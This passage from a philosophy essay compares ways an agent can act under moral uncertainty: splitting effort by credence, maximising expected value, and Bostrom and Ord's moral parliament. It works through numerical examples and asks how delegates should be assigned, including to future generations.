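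Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours and takes three outlooks seriously. Under the first, severe harms to living people take priority. Under the second, small benefits add up, and under the third, the future takes priority. The agent thinks these outlooks have a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of being right, respectively. The table shows the value of an hour of each kind of work under each outlook.

| Outlook | Weight | Disease | Small fixes | Catastrophe |
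|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harms first | 50% | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Small benefits add up | 30% | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| The future first | 20% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Splitting the hours by weight gives 500 to the disease, 300 to small fixes and 200 to the catastrophe. An agent that maximises expected value instead works out what an hour is worth on average:

disease: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4
small fixes: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.5
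catastrophe: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

It spends all 1,000 hours on the disease, for 6,400 expected units. The split yields only 4,970.

Now suppose that under the third outlook, an hour on the catastrophe is worth x units instead of 10. The catastrophe's average becomes 1.6 + 0.2x, which is higher than the disease's 6.4 when x is above 24. If x is 1,000, the average is 201.6, and the agent spends every hour on the catastrophe because of an outlook it considers 80 per cent likely to be wrong. Cutting that outlook's weight to 0.1 per cent would prevent this, but the problem would return if someone argued for raising x to a million.

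With the split, the third outlook gets 200 hours however large its numbers are. That is the main attraction of splitting, but also a drawback. If x has a one in five chance of being 1,000, the split yields 44,570 expected units when the agent could have had 201,600. Someone who believes the numbers will find it hard to justify giving up more than three-quarters of the value just to be fair to theories, which aren't harmed by unequal treatment.

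The usual reply is that we don't know what the numbers mean. Averaging requires a common scale, and the outlooks differ on what to measure. In the table, the top-ranked work under each outlook is worth 10, so no outlook can dominate just because its numbers are bigger. But this scaling discards the third outlook's central claim, which is that far more is at stake in the future than in anything else. Setting x = 1,000 preserves that claim, but then the third outlook alone determines the result. I know of no neutral scale that avoids both problems, and an agent that averages still has to choose a scale.

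Splitting is easier to defend when returns diminish, which was one of Karnofsky's reasons for it. Suppose each outlook values a different kind of work and nothing else, and each doubling of the hours spent on that work adds the same amount of value. The agent then maximises expected value by dividing its hours in proportion to each outlook's weight multiplied by its stakes. If the stakes are equal, the outlooks get 500, 300 and 200 hours, the same as dividing them by weight alone. If the third outlook's stakes are a hundred times larger, the hours become 24, 14 and 962. Diminishing returns therefore justify giving every outlook some hours, but nearly all the hours still go to an outlook whose stakes are far larger than the others'.

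### The moral parliament

A fixed split also wastes hours when jobs are all-or-nothing. Suppose the agent divides its 2,003 hours among the same three outlooks, with only the original four problems to work on. The first outlook's share is 1,001.5 hours, enough to solve the puzzle and cure the disease. The second's is 600.9 hours, but correcting the form takes only two, and the rest go unused. The third's is 400.6 hours, which achieve nothing because the work on the catastrophe takes 1,000.

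If the hours that the first two outlooks didn't need went to the third, it would have exactly 1,000, and the agent could finish everything. Because of the deadline, the agent would have to work on the catastrophe before the disease, which would be a concession by the first outlook. The agent might do the form first in return for the second outlook's spare hours.

In 2009, Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, that would allow such bargains. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the agent thinks it is to be true, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the agent should do. Delegates whose theory puts enormous weight on one issue can give way on others to win support for it, but a theory doesn't get more delegates because it implies that more is at stake.

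Under ordinary majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore all the others. If three groups held 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the largest could make a deal with one of the smaller groups and leave the other with nothing. Bostrom proposed that delegates act as though an option with 20 per cent of the votes had a 20 per cent chance of winning. This gives every group something to bargain with, even though the agent actually does whatever gets the most votes.

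The parliament is a clever idea, but nobody can run it without filling in a lot of detail. The result depends on who proposes the options, the order in which delegates vote, and what happens if talks fail, so two people who set it up differently could get different answers from the same weights. A group might threaten to support something that another group considers horrible unless it gets its way. The delegates also have to believe something false about the voting, which is awkward if they are supposed to represent the best thinking of each theory. Averaging relies on a questionable scale, but it at least produces an answer.

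### Who gets a delegate?

Both splitting and the parliament need weights, and someone has to choose them. If the weights are the agent's own probabilities, its judgement still sets the ranking, and a few thousand stories about sweatshirts might change that judgement. If the weights are the shares of people who hold each outlook, the agent needs to ask a fair sample of those affected, and it will give a large share of its hours to a popular outlook even if that outlook is mistaken.

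How the outlooks are divided up can affect the result. If a foundation splits its budget equally between three outlooks, people who care about the future can raise their share from a third to a half by splitting into two groups, one that fears pandemics and one that fears AI. Weighting each outlook by its probability or by the number of people who hold it prevents this, because the two new groups share the old group's weight.

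Giving each affected person one delegate avoids having to list outlooks, and it fits Scanlon's concern with what an agent could justify to each individual. But it isn't obvious who counts as affected. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today have delegates, future people get attention only if someone alive now chooses to speak for them. If future people have delegates too, those delegates outnumber ours by 12,500 to one, even on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of 10¹⁴ future people. They would then win every vote, just as the interests of future people prevailed when the agent maximised expected value.

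A parliament could reserve a fixed share of its seats, perhaps a tenth or a third, for representatives of future generations. No calculation gives the right share, and people alive today would have to set it. They could at least publish the figure and review it every few years, so that anyone who thought it too high or too low could challenge it.
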